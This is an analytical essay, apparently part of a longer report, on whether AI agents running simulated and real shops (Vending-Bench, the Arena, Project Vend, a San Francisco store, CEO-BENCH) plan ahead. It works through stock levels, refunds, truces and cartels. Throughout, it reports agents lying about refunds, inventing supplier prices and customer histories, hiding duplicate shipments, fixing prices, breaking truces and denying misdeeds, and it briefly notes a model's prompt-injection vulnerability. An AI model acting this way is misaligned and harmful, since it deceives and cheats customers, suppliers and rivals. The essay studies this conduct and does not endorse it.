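The second formula omits the $117 because each unsold can counts toward net worth at the $1.95 the agent paid for it. Net worth changes only when a can sells, by the $1.05 profit.

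| Days left | New cans sold | Change in final balance | Change in net worth | Most new cans that could sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60 | +$63.00 | +$63.00 | 64 |
| 14 | 45 | +$18.00 | +$47.25 | 45 |
| 10 | 19 | −$60.00 | +$19.95 | 19 |
| 7 | 0 | −$117.00 | $0.00 | 0 |

With 17 days left, the order is equally good under both rules. With ten days left, it loses $60 for an agent scored on its final bank balance and gains $19.95 for one scored on net worth. Under the bank-balance rule, the order breaks even with about 13 days left.

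An agent trying to maximize its final balance could still order 19 cans for $37.05 with ten days left, sell them for $57 and keep the full $19.95 profit. Its orders should shrink as the end approaches, and in the last week it should order no Red Bull at all. That agent would look timid, or as if it had lost interest in the business, although it would be planning more carefully than one that kept ordering 60 cans at a time.

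Andon Labs scores Vending-Bench 2 on the final bank balance alone, so ending with a lot of unsold stock is a mistake. In the first version, unsold stock didn't lower an agent's score unless buying it had kept the agent from buying something better. The six Sonnet and o3-mini runs whose gains were all outside their bank balance would have shown no profit under the new rule, though the models might have behaved differently if they had been scored on cash.

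An agent that expected the shop to stay open after the last day would still buy 60 cans with ten days left, because the 41 unsold on the last day would sell in the following week and the order would eventually earn its $63. So a large order in the last days of Vending-Bench 2 could be a sign of a lasting goal, but an agent that had lost track of the date would place the same order.

The calculation also depends on the count of 46 cans being right. Sonnet counted the cans in the machine but not the storeroom, so there may have been more Red Bull than it reported in its email. If the storeroom held another 60 cans, the order would be a bad one even with 17 days left. Customers would want about 110 cans in that time and the agent would already have 106, so it would sell only four of the new ones. The final balance would fall by $105, even though the agent's reasoning about weekend peaks and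 average sales would be as good as before.

### Too little stock

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models on Vending-Bench 2 and often left its machine mostly empty, while Opus 4.7 kept its machine stocked.

An agent can save cash by leaving its vending machine empty. A good planner should aim for this in the last week of the year, but for most of the year it is expensive. By the Red Bull figures, one empty slot loses 6.5 sales a day at $1.05 each, or $6.83, which is more than three times the $2 daily fee for the whole machine. An agent would need a very good use for its cash to justify that loss.

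Opus 4.8 probably didn't leave slots empty to save money, since it spent freely elsewhere. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

Paying a membership fee now for better terms later is an ordinary investment. Suppose the offer had been genuine and had halved the price of every product. Suppose also that all twelve slots of a machine like the one in the first Vending-Bench had sold as fast as Red Bull, at 78 cans a day in total. The discount would then have saved about $76 a day and repaid the $9,000 fee in about four months. That estimate is generous, since Red Bull was the top earner in Sonnet's run and most products would save less. Such a membership might just have paid off if bought early enough in the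 year.

But Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half of what Opus 4.8 paid, so a few emails could have secured a discount of that size. Andon Labs lists the payment among the model's losses to scam suppliers and doesn't report the agent working out how long the fee would take to earn back. Without such a calculation, the payment is weak evidence of investing, even if the agent believed the offer.

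Anthropic separately found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where the model acts as an agent. For example, it was more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in an email or web page to override the agent's instructions. A dishonest sales pitch is a different kind of attack, but a model too ready to act on what it reads could fall for both.

Andon Labs suspects that forgetting explains much of the poor result. When an agent's history outgrows its context window, the software can replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7, which more than doubled the number of compactions. If the summaries left out which slots were empty or which orders were outstanding, the machine could have run low on stock without any decision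 to hold back. Andon Labs reran the test at a lower reasoning setting, and Opus 4.8 did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. The rerun supports the forgetting explanation but doesn't prove it, because the lower setting changed the amount of reasoning as well as the amount of forgetting.

The same may have happened at the Stockholm café, for a different reason. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), an article on a Vietnamese entertainment site, reports that the café's display case was empty in November because Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food over the summer. Some pastries had gone unsold and been thrown away, and the agent wanted to eliminate the waste. It kept one food item, a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that lasts a long time at room temperature. Customers came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat, and left. The article dates the café's handover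 to June, about two months too late, so its other details may also be unreliable.

If the account is right, Mona was avoiding a visible loss at the expense of a larger one that never appeared in its figures. Shops that sell perishable goods face a standard trade-off. It is worth stocking one more bun as long as

(chance of selling it) × (price) > (cost)

Suppose a bun costs a café $1.50 and sells for $4. The café should keep adding buns to its order until the chance of selling the last one drops to 37.5%. It will then throw away at least one bun on most days, so a café that never throws any away is ordering too little.

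Mona's choice has some merit, because the café logs fewer than ten purchases on most days and even the first bun might not be worth ordering. But some customers left at lunchtime without buying anything, which suggests that the empty case was partly responsible for the low sales. Mona had a figure for discarded food to reduce, while the sales data did not include these lost customers. Cutting orders reduced spending, but nothing in the account suggests that Mona wanted the money for anything later.

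### "Far deeper reserves"

In one message, Opus 4.8 treated cash as worth holding for a later price war. It was competing in the Arena, where several agents run vending machines at the same location, and was trying to get a rival to return to an agreed price. It wrote that in a full price war, "Jordan and I have far deeper reserves" and the rival would "bleed out first".

This reasoning seems sound. A firm with more money can sell at a loss for longer, and a rival that knows this may give in without a price war. Cash held for that purpose is an investment even if the firm never spends it, because the benefit comes from the rival believing that the firm could.

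The threat is weaker in a vending simulation than in most real markets. If the Arena charges the same $2 a day as the solo game, a rival with only $500 could stop selling and still pay its fees for 250 days. It would lose its profits in the meantime, which is a good reason to avoid a price war, but it would lose them however much cash its opponent had. The opponent's reserves would matter only if the rival also sold below cost. Opus 4.8 would also lower its own score for as long as the price war lasted.

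More importantly, Opus 4.8 describes in the message how it could use money it already had, but not why it had the money. This would count as saving only if Opus 4.8 had earlier passed up a worthwhile purchase to be ready for a fight, and Andon Labs doesn't report that it did. A successful vending business builds up cash even without planning to, because a full machine needs only so much restocking. Opus 4.8 was also counting an ally's money along with its own. Still, the message shows that the model can recognize what a reserve is for and will say so when it wants something from a competitor, which is more than the earlier examples show.

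### Metal cubes and store credit

Claudius's heaviest loss in the first phase of Project Vend came from metal cubes. The purchases could look like stockpiling in the accounts, but Anthropic traces the craze to one employee's light-hearted request for a tungsten cube.

Claudius's mistake was the price of the cubes, not the quantity. Customers had asked for cubes that week, so it had no need to predict a shortage or a rise in price. But it quoted prices without doing any research, even into what the cubes cost, so it can't have been accepting a loss on purpose to bring in later business, as shops sometimes do.

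The system prompt's bankruptcy rule and limit on order size would not have prevented the loss on the cubes, which came from selling them too cheaply. An employee later suggested taking pre-orders for special items, and Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service to do so. Pre-orders keep a shop from being left with goods nobody wants, but it still loses money on any item it sells below cost.

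Claudius was better at managing routine stock, monitoring its inventory and reordering when items ran low. It usually responded to high demand by buying more, and only once by raising a price, when it increased Sumo Citrus from $2.50 to $2.95. Raising the price of a scarce item is another way to provide for later, because the stock lasts longer and earns more.

The San Francisco shop also sells a tungsten cube. Luna, the agent that runs the shop, told Sherwood News that the cube cost $162 and sold for $225, a margin of 28%. Luna called it a "high-potential product" even though it sold more slowly than the tea and chocolate, which Luna said often had margins of 30% to 40%. At those margins, $162 spent on tea and chocolate brings in a profit of $69 to $108 each time the stock sells out, and the shop can then reinvest the money. A cube brings in $63 once, whenever somebody buys it. The cube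 may still be worth stocking because it gets people to talk, as Luna suggested, but tea and chocolate are a better way to grow the shop's money.

In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs describes a Claude Sonnet 4 agent at another of the vending machines that sold $50 of store credit for $1 during a "Happy Hour". A customer, whom the report calls Ben, offered to buy 1,000 of these credits for $1,000, to give the agent "up-front capital to grow the business". The agent agreed enthusiastically and first offered him $1,000 of credit. When he told it to redo the sums, it raised the figure to $50,000 and called the deal "an incredible business investment". It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the new credit, so it received no cash.

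Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000 and compares the scheme to a loan with terrible interest. Borrowing is close to the opposite of saving, because the agent gets money today and owes goods later. Here the agent didn't even keep the money, yet in a later message to Andon Labs it still listed Ben's $1,000 as a major cash injection and warned that the business risked bankruptcy without it. By then it expected to spend about $493,345 on goods for orders that had brought in $40.

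The agent's frequent mentions of capital and growth are weak evidence that it was concerned with the future. Ben introduced the idea of up-front capital, and the agent repeated it more enthusiastically. It could have checked the deal by multiplying 1,000 by $50 and asking where the goods would come from. It did the multiplication only when Ben asked, and treated the result as good news.

None of Andon Labs' seven office machines had made a meaningful profit by then, even though company staff regularly stepped in to help. Together the machines had taken in a little over $14,000. Andon Labs said its agents handled smaller tasks well but struggled with long-term planning and regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

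### Candles in San Francisco

The shop that Luna runs in Cow Hollow became known within weeks of opening for having too many candles. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of an April New York Times report, describes candles "in all shapes, sizes and smells" beside a few board games, some books and jars of honey. The reporter joked that Luna could not stop ordering candles. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a reprinted Bloomberg report, gives a milder account. It says that Luna ordered too many types of scented candle, but that Andon Labs otherwise thought the agent was pretty decent at managing inventory.

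Stocking too many types of candle is easier to justify than stocking too many of the same candle. A new shop doesn't know what its customers like, and buying a little of everything is a reasonable way to find out. The person who played the first Vending-Bench stocked a wide variety of items to see which ones sold. If Luna was doing the same, the surplus candles came from a useful test of what customers wanted. But the shop would then have to stop ordering the ones that didn't sell, and neither report describes Luna doing that.

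Luna might also have been stocking up. Candles keep for years and sell best in winter, and the shop has a three-year lease, so buying extra in April could have made sense if the price was good. But nobody has reported Luna giving this reason, and Luna's other bulk purchase makes it less likely. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

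A thousand covers would last a staff of three most of a year if each person used one a day, so buying that many was a little ambitious but not absurd. But the agent later lost track of what the covers were for. Andon Labs' founders told the Times that they were less impressed with Luna's memory than with the employee handbook it had written. Bloomberg also names the lack of long-term memory as a limit on such agents.

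Poor memory could also explain the candles. A model choosing goods for a boutique like this one will naturally think of candles, and will think of them again if it can't easily see that it did so last week. Sonnet did something similar in the first Vending-Bench when it ordered drinks it already had in storage. This is a guess, but it would explain the repetition better than a plan to sell candles later.

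In April, the Times and Bloomberg both put the shop's losses so far at about $13,000, although Business Today had called it "reportedly profitable" that month. By Luna's accounting, the shop needed to take in around $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* lists "large unnecessary orders" among Luna's mistakes and reports that the agent thought it could turn a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

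Luna's shop had lost $40,000 by mid-August, according to World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元*, which relays the San Francisco Standard. In September, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, which implies almost the same loss. The shop may have nearly stopped losing money, but it is more likely that the two outlets used the same rough figure. Revenue over about five months was roughly $20,000, or about $130 a day, which is about a quarter of what Luna had said the shop needed. Andon Labs has to pay Anthropic about as much for the AI model as the shop took in.

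These totals don't show how much of the money went on surplus stock. Rent on the shop is $7,500 a month, so five months' rent comes to $37,500, nearly the whole loss. If the rent comes out of Luna's budget, the candles account for little of the loss. If Andon Labs pays it separately, then Luna has spent the missing $40,000, and most likely the $20,000 of revenue too, on wages, fittings and goods, and over-ordering could be a large part of that.

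Luna's high prices probably slowed sales. According to etailment, the shop was asking $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. Unsold books tie up cash, just as a cupboard of candles does.

The losses also built up under more than one model. The shop opened with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which placed the candle orders. By July it was running on Claude Fable 5, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The second model inherited the first one's storeroom, prices and staff, so the September figures are weak evidence of how either would have managed the money alone.

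## Reputation, refunds and agreements with rivals

A shop's accounts record surplus candles but not goodwill. If a shop refunds a customer who then keeps buying for a year, the accounts show a loss on one day and ordinary sales after that. The refund was an investment only if the shop had reason to expect that those sales depended on it.

A rough formula covers this case. Let R be the refund, q the increase in the chance that the customer keeps buying, m the weekly profit from that customer, and W the number of weeks left. The refund pays for itself when

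q × m × W > R

Suppose a $5 refund makes a customer 25 percentage points more likely to stay, and the customer brings in $2 of profit a week. The refund needs more than ten weeks to earn back its cost, so an agent running a shop for one year should pay it until about week 42. If the customer brings in only 50 cents a week, the refund needs more than 40 weeks. If customers forget how the shop treated them, a refund doesn't make them more likely to stay, so it never earns back its cost, however patient the agent is.

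A reputation is therefore worth paying for when customers remember how they were treated, their future business is valuable enough, and the interaction is not about to end. The same conditions apply to agreements with competitors.

### When keeping a truce pays

In Vending-Bench Arena, a truce is an agreement between rival agents not to undercut each other's prices. In an invented example, two agents each earn $30 a day while they keep a truce. If one undercuts the other, it earns $45 a day until its rival responds. A price war follows, and each earns $10 a day until the end of the game.

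With T days left and a rival that takes d days to respond, the agent's totals are

keeping the truce = 30 × T

breaking it today = 45 × d + 10 × (T − d)

For the d days before the rival retaliates, breaking the truce earns $15 a day more than keeping it. After that, it earns $20 a day less. Keeping the truce therefore earns more overall whenever T, the number of days left, is greater than 1.75 × d. If the rival retaliates the next day, the truce is worth keeping with two or more days left, since it earns $60 over two days and breaking it earns $55. If the rival takes a week to notice, breaking the truce earns more with 12 or fewer days left. With 12 days left, breaking it earns $365 and keeping it earns $360, while with 13 days left, breaking it earns $375 and keeping it earns $390.

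| Days until the rival responds | Breaking beats keeping the truce to the end with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day left |
| 3 | 5 or fewer days left |
| 7 | 12 or fewer days left |
| 14 | 24 or fewer days left |
| 30 | 52 or fewer days left |

With 12 days left and a rival that takes a week to notice, a careful planner with no scruples would keep the truce for five more days and undercut only in the last seven, when retaliation would come too late. That earns $465, more than either of the other options. On these figures, such an agent would keep its word for nearly the whole year, so breaking a truce in March suggests impatience.

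But the figures hold only if the rival does not cheat first. If both agents expect each other to undercut on the last day, neither has a reason to keep the truce the day before, because keeping it would bring $30 and then $10, while breaking it would bring $45 and then $10. The same argument applies to each earlier day, back to the start of the year. This reasoning, called backward induction, implies that two perfectly calculating agents with a known end date would never keep a truce. Some trust is enough to prevent this. With two days left, an agent that plans to cheat on the last day should still keep the truce today if it thinks the chance that its rival will keep it tomorrow is above about 43%.

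The price war may also be short. If the rival forgives and agrees to a new truce after five days, the agent gains $105 from a week of unnoticed undercutting and loses $100 in the war. Breaking truces would then be profitable at any time of year.

Finally, the agent may want to beat its rival more than it wants to make money. A price war that costs each of them $20 a day doesn't change the gap between them, while every day of undercutting widens it. An agent with that aim should break the truce at once. It is unclear whether the Arena agents had this aim. Andon Labs says the scoring is individual, but TechRepublic describes the mission as making more money than the other models.

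### Who remembers in the simulation

Customers in Vending-Bench 2 probably don't remember how the agent treated them. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price as factors that affect sales. Past refunds are not on the list, although the wording allows for other factors. The first Vending-Bench calculated sales with a formula that ignored past treatment, and Vending-Bench 2 keeps its basic design. Andon Labs says customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, which leaves little room for loyalty.

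The scoring rule also limits what goodwill is worth. Under the system prompt, "unrealized potential profits" do not count toward the agent's balance, so it gets no credit for a customer's willingness to come back next year.

The evidence about suppliers is more indirect. They haggle, so a regular buyer might hope for better terms, but even a trusted supplier can go out of business at any time, which makes a long relationship less valuable. One incident suggests that suppliers do not check a customer's history. According to the unofficial website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was "a loyal customer ordering 500+ units monthly exclusively from you", although it had bought from the supplier's competitors. A wholesaler with order records could have checked the 500-unit claim, but this supplier cut its prices by 40%.

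Rivals in the Arena are the parties most likely to remember how an agent treated them, because they are agents too, with mailboxes and notes. Opus 4.6 seems to have expected them to remember. Futurism reports that it deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. The denial would have been pointless unless the agent thought its rivals could still hold the matter against it.

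Refund decisions in Vending-Bench 2 are therefore weak evidence about an agent's foresight, because an agent that ignores a request may have judged the simulation correctly, and one that pays may be following a rule about fairness. How an agent treats its rivals is better evidence.

### Refunds in the simulation

Opus 4.6 promised refunds that it did not pay. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, lied about refunds. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 counted "Refund Avoidance" in its year-end reflection as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars.

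A false promise of a refund is an odd way to treat a customer. If customers remember, it should anger them more than a refusal would. If they don't, the promise achieves nothing, and the agent could have ignored the email. The agent may have hoped that a kind reply would end the correspondence, or it may have been polite out of habit, without connecting the promise to its decision to keep the money.

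Avoiding refunds saved Opus 4.6 hundreds of dollars, which can account for only part of its lead of about $2,500 over Gemini 3 Pro. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* attributes the model's profits to bending the rules and presents refund avoidance as one of its tricks.

Claude Opus 5 went further, paying customers a total of $8.54 over six Arena runs, TechRepublic reports, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. That is about $1.42 a year for Opus 5 and, if Sol's total covers the same six runs, about $109 a year for Sol. The difference is roughly 1.5% of what either model had at the end. Sol still won by about $400 on average, but this doesn't show that refunds brought customers back. Sol may have won because of its prices or purchasing, and the two models may have received different numbers of complaints.

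In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save both money and tokens because there was "no clear penalty". It was looking ahead, since it considered the later consequences of not paying and found none. Under the scoring rule, that is the right way to decide. But there is no sign that it tested its conclusion, for instance by comparing sales before and after it stopped paying. Real shops can rarely establish so easily that an unhappy customer doesn't matter, and an agent that did the same there would be assuming that its customers forget.

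Newer models have not become more generous. Andon Labs reports that in September's runs Opus 5.5 refused customer refunds and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. Claude Fable 5 justified skipping a payment by saying its customers were only part of the simulation.

### What the agents told their suppliers

Opus 4.6's claim of loyalty is close to the opposite of an investment in reputation. An agent that invests would place regular orders first, perhaps at a slightly higher price, and ask for better terms once it had become a valuable customer. Opus 4.6 asked for better terms without doing this first. Inc., the American business magazine, reports that when a supplier offered a discount, the agent replied that other distributors were quoting much less, around $0.50 to $0.80 for a packet of chips. Andon Labs says the agent made these quotes up.

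The agent placed only one more order with the supplier that had cut its prices by 40%. If the new price was good, an agent thinking about the rest of the year would have kept buying there. The agent may have found something cheaper, but the negotiation looks more like a tactic for one purchase than the start of a plan.

A dishonest agent can still show foresight. On day 6 of a solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda. According to Andon Labs, that supplier had refused its request for a $1.00 price, and it then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00. The competitor matched the false price. If the machine sold 6.5 of these sodas a day, the rate for Red Bull in the earlier example, the lie would save about $2.28 a day, or roughly $800 over the rest of the year. The new supplier had no way to check the claim, so the agent risked little by making it.

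On day 200 of another solo run, Opus 5.5 took the real prices from a supplier that had closed, lowered them by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its old terms. It also described about three weeks of business as "months". This false history suggests that the agent understood why suppliers value long-standing customers.

Some of the misconduct put supplier relationships at more risk. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had never charged it for and continued to sell stock it had promised to take off sale. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from its suppliers and recorded this in its notes as a policy. A supplier that noticed could refuse the next order or demand payment. The agents may have judged that no supplier would notice, but Grok at least expected more duplicate shipments, since it wrote a policy for them.

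Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. The published examples come from days 6, 200 and 303, so the deception wasn't limited to the last weeks. But Andon Labs chose these examples to illustrate a type of behavior, and they don't show how often it happened at different times of the year.

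Models can also score highly without lying. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, earned more than any other model on the company's September leaderboard.

### Price cartels

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to keep prices up. Joining one can raise profits immediately, so it is not necessarily an investment. If a can costs an agent $1 and sells for $2, a 34% price rise across all the machines lifts the profit on each can from $1 to $1.68, and every member gains on the first day as long as most customers still buy. A member invests later, when it could take its rivals' customers by undercutting them but doesn't, because it wants the agreement to last. Counts of kept and broken agreements are therefore better evidence of foresight than counts of cartels.

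In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing scheme that raised bottled water to $3. "My pricing coordination worked!" it wrote. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 4.8 later joined an agreement that raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Opus 4.8 later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". It had evidently worked out what makes an agreement last, because it threatened a price war to try to make cheaters lose more later than they gained at first, as in the truce example.

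The same model sometimes refused to collude, usually because it feared the consequences. In one case it described coordinating prices as risky and probably against the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Of these two reasons, only fear of punishment requires the agent to consider the future. Both kinds of refusal have the same effect on a balance sheet, but an agent that refuses out of fear may start colluding once it learns that nobody punishes collusion. In the Arena it could learn this easily, since reports to the management address had no effect.

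Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares two Claude models more systematically. In five Arena runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, while GPT-5.5 never did. Because five runs are few, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

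Part of the difference arises because Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. Even after allowing for that, Fable 5 wrote about coordination more than twice as often.

Fable 5 cited both future gains and present pressures. It called one agreement risky because it was "technically collusion" but thought the payoff could be significant. In another case it considered a deal with a rival because cheap competition was hurting them both. Earlier in that run it had ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but it dropped that position during a bad stretch of trading. This fits an agent responding to falling margins better than one following a plan for the year.

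Collusion doesn't seem to have helped Fable 5, which finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. Its agreements may have helped GPT-5.5, since a seller outside a cartel can slightly undercut the members and win most of the customers, especially when customers almost always choose the cheapest machine.

### Broken truces

The best evidence on whether agents keep agreements comes from the July Arena round between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. The table lists these counts with the other results on collusion.

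| Model | Setting | What it did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 Arena runs | The only model to propose price-fixing | Andon Labs |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 runs of other simulations | Formed cartels in 9 | Andon Labs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 runs of other simulations | Formed cartels in 4 | Andon Labs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 Arena runs | Proposed or joined cartels in all 6; broke 11 truces | Andon Labs, TechRepublic |
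| GPT-5.6 Sol | The July Arena round | Broke 2 truces | TechRepublic |
| Kimi K3 | The July Arena round | Broke 1 truce | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 Arena games | Rejected collusion about thirty times | Andon Labs |

The raw counts may exaggerate how much the models differ in honesty. An agent can only break a truce it has agreed to, and Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every game. If it made four times as many agreements as Sol, a good part of the gap would disappear. A fairer comparison is the share of its truces that each model kept, which requires knowing how many it made.

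It is also unclear how its rivals reacted. Opus 5 had two rivals in each of six games, so 11 breaks could mean that it cheated nearly every rival once. Or some rivals may have forgiven it and signed a new truce, in which case the price wars were short and Opus 5 lost little by breaking an agreement.

Knowing when in the year the truces ended would help distinguish foresight from impatience, but TechRepublic gives only totals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), a short trade-press report, also gives only totals and likewise mistakes Opus 5's solo balance for an Arena result. In its account, the models began to coordinate after learning that their machines would compete on a busy street. Sol proposed a minimum price but "soon" sold below it, which is the report's one clue about timing.

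If that happened in the first weeks, the approach of the end can't explain it. With the invented figures above, breaking a truce with 300 days left earns more than keeping it to the end only if the rival takes at least 172 days to respond. In the Arena a rival should notice much sooner, because its own sales would collapse. Sol might have expected a short price war or cared mainly about beating its rivals. It might also have proposed the minimum without meaning to keep it, or forgotten the promise when it later adjusted its prices. Sol still won the round, which is weak evidence that the punishment was mild.

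Opus 5's proposals also changed during its runs. It recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements, and later suggested price floors or dividing products between the machines. Dividing products is more durable than sharing a price, because if one agent sells sodas and the other sells snacks, neither can undercut the other without stocking goods it promised not to sell, which the rival could see by visiting the machine. Dividing a market is also illegal, so the change did not solve the legal problem the model had identified.

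The three models in the September games did not collude. Their average balances were higher than those in July, but the models were different, so the balances aren't directly comparable. Opus 5.5 rejected collusion about thirty times while continuing to lie to suppliers and refuse refunds. An agent protecting its reputation for profit would have little reason to refuse collusion but lie to suppliers, who mattered at least as much to its income as its rivals did. Its behavior looks more like the result of a specific rule against price-fixing, perhaps one it acquired in training.

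### Goodwill in real shops

Project Vend had conditions, missing from the simulations, that gave Claudius a reason to care about its reputation. Its customers worked together, walked past the machine every day and could tell each other how Claudius had treated them. Its published instructions also set no end date.

The agent had less reason to spend heavily on keeping customers. Andon Labs counted more than 500 users behind the roughly $14,000 of sales from its office machines, or about $28 per user. Even if half of that had been profit, the average customer would have been worth $14 over the whole period. Giving such a customer a free can of soda to keep them could make sense, but selling $50 store credits for $1, as another agent did, could not.

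Generosity can also give an agent a reputation for giving in. Customers who learn that insisting works will insist more often and tell their colleagues. A shopkeeper thinking about next month would consider this before giving any discount. Claudius brought discounts back within days of abolishing them, which suggests that it did not consider this.

In the second phase, under Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, the shop gave fewer discounts but more refunds and store credits. Whether it gave away more or less overall depends on the amounts, as two invented examples show. A shop that gave 100 discounts of $1, ten refunds of $10 and ten credits of $10 in a month would give away $300, counting credits at face value. With discounts down 80%, refunds tripled and credits doubled, it would give away $20, $300 and $200, or $520 in all. If the original discounts had been worth $5 each, the total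 would have fallen from $700 to $600.

Unlike a refund, a store credit also gives the customer a reason to return. At the 50% margin that Cash demanded, a $10 credit costs the shop only $5 in goods, or more if the customer would have bought the same goods anyway. A manager who wanted repeat business would therefore lean toward credits, but under Cash, refunds grew faster than credits.

Cash could still have been approving lenient treatment to build loyalty, if the approvals went to people who bought often. Anthropic had given the shop a customer database, so someone could check whether the refunds went to regular buyers and whether those people bought more afterwards. Until someone does, Anthropic's suspicion that training made Claude too agreeable is the better explanation.

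### Donors and audiences in the AI Village

The donors to the AI Village's first project, a charity fundraiser, are real people who can remember the agents, and someone who has given once may well give again. But Sage soon replaces each goal with a new one, so the agents may never run another fundraiser.

This makes an agent's treatment of donors after the deadline a better test than the money it raised before. An agent working only toward the assigned goal should ask for donations until the last day and then stop. It would have no reason to send a thank-you message in the final hour, because the message could not bring in more money before the deadline. An agent that cared about its cause or its reputation beyond the deadline would send one anyway. It might also report how the charity had used the money, or keep a list of people to contact again.

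An audience is an even better case, because it can outlast the goal that created it. The agents keep their online accounts when the task changes. Followers an agent gains while promoting an event could later become customers of its merchandise shop, and Sage has set goals of both kinds. An agent that posted regularly during an unrelated task would spend part of its working day, which lasts only a few hours, on something that might help with a goal it hadn't yet received.

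The fundraising total can't show whether any agent did this. To find out, someone would have to go through the messages sent after each change of goal and separate those an agent initiated from replies to people who had written to it. Replies would be weak evidence, since an unread message in the inbox is enough to prompt one. A post to old followers, in a week when nothing in the instructions or the chat mentioned them, would be much stronger evidence that the agent valued the relationship itself, unless its saved notes had told it to keep posting.

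## Spending now for later growth

An agent that spends on growth might pay for research, training or a second shop. The vending simulations offer few chances to do this, since a fully stocked machine needs little more money. Several research groups have built simulations in which agents must constantly decide whether to make such investments.

### A software company with a million dollars

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of a fictional subscription-software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and it goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The score is the cash left at the end. Each simulated week, the agent can take any number of actions, such as setting prices, buying advertising or paying for market research.

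The main long-term investment is product quality. Daily development raises quality by

β × log(1 + x / χ)

where x is the day's spending and β and χ are constants. For development aimed at one group of customers, χ is about $5,000, so doubling the daily spending from $5,000 to $10,000 raises the gain by only about 58%. The agent can also start research projects, which cost money now and improve the product by an uncertain amount after an uncertain delay.

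Customers react slowly because they review their subscriptions on monthly billing dates and their satisfaction is a running average of recent experience. Unhappy customers also damage the company's reputation, which slows the arrival of new customers. An agent that stops development therefore saves money the same day but loses customers over the following months. Competitors also copy part of the company's general improvements, so customers come to expect more. Improvements made for one customer group are harder to copy.

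Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Bankruptcy ended 25 of the 48 runs, and only three models finished a run above $1 million. They also tested a simple rule-based program with no language model.

| Agent | Best final cash | Bankrupt runs | Behavior in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15,756,408 | Not applicable | Steady spending on one customer group |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 of 3 | Kept revising its plan and held a modest customer base to the end |
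| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 of 3 | Grew fastest, then wound down to no customers by day 420 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 of 3 | Grew early, became passive and had no customers by mid-run |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 of 3 | Cut spending early to protect its cash |

In its best run, Fable 5 spent so much on advertising, development, server capacity and operations that its balance fell to about $626,000 by day 30. At that rate it would have run out of money around day 80. The spending paid off, but it was risky. Another Fable 5 run went bankrupt around day 385, and two of GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs failed around day 190.

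Opus 4.7 was much more careful, and its notes repeatedly favored waiting and spending less, but it still lost 93% of its starting money in its best run. A company with running costs and too few customers loses money every day, however little it spends on growth, so Chen and colleagues call protecting cash an unreliable guide to success in their simulation.

Investment should also stop when it can no longer pay off. On day 469, Fable 5 wrote a program to forecast its cash over the last weeks, which included a plan to cut weekly operations spending from $35,000 to $7,000. Operations spending keeps customers satisfied, but by the final week there was little time left for that to bring in money.

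The rule-based program spent $6,000 a day on improving the product for its chosen group, $200 a day on general development and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising. It would have stopped if its cash had fallen to $100,000. With no revenue and no other costs, it could have kept this up for about 130 days.

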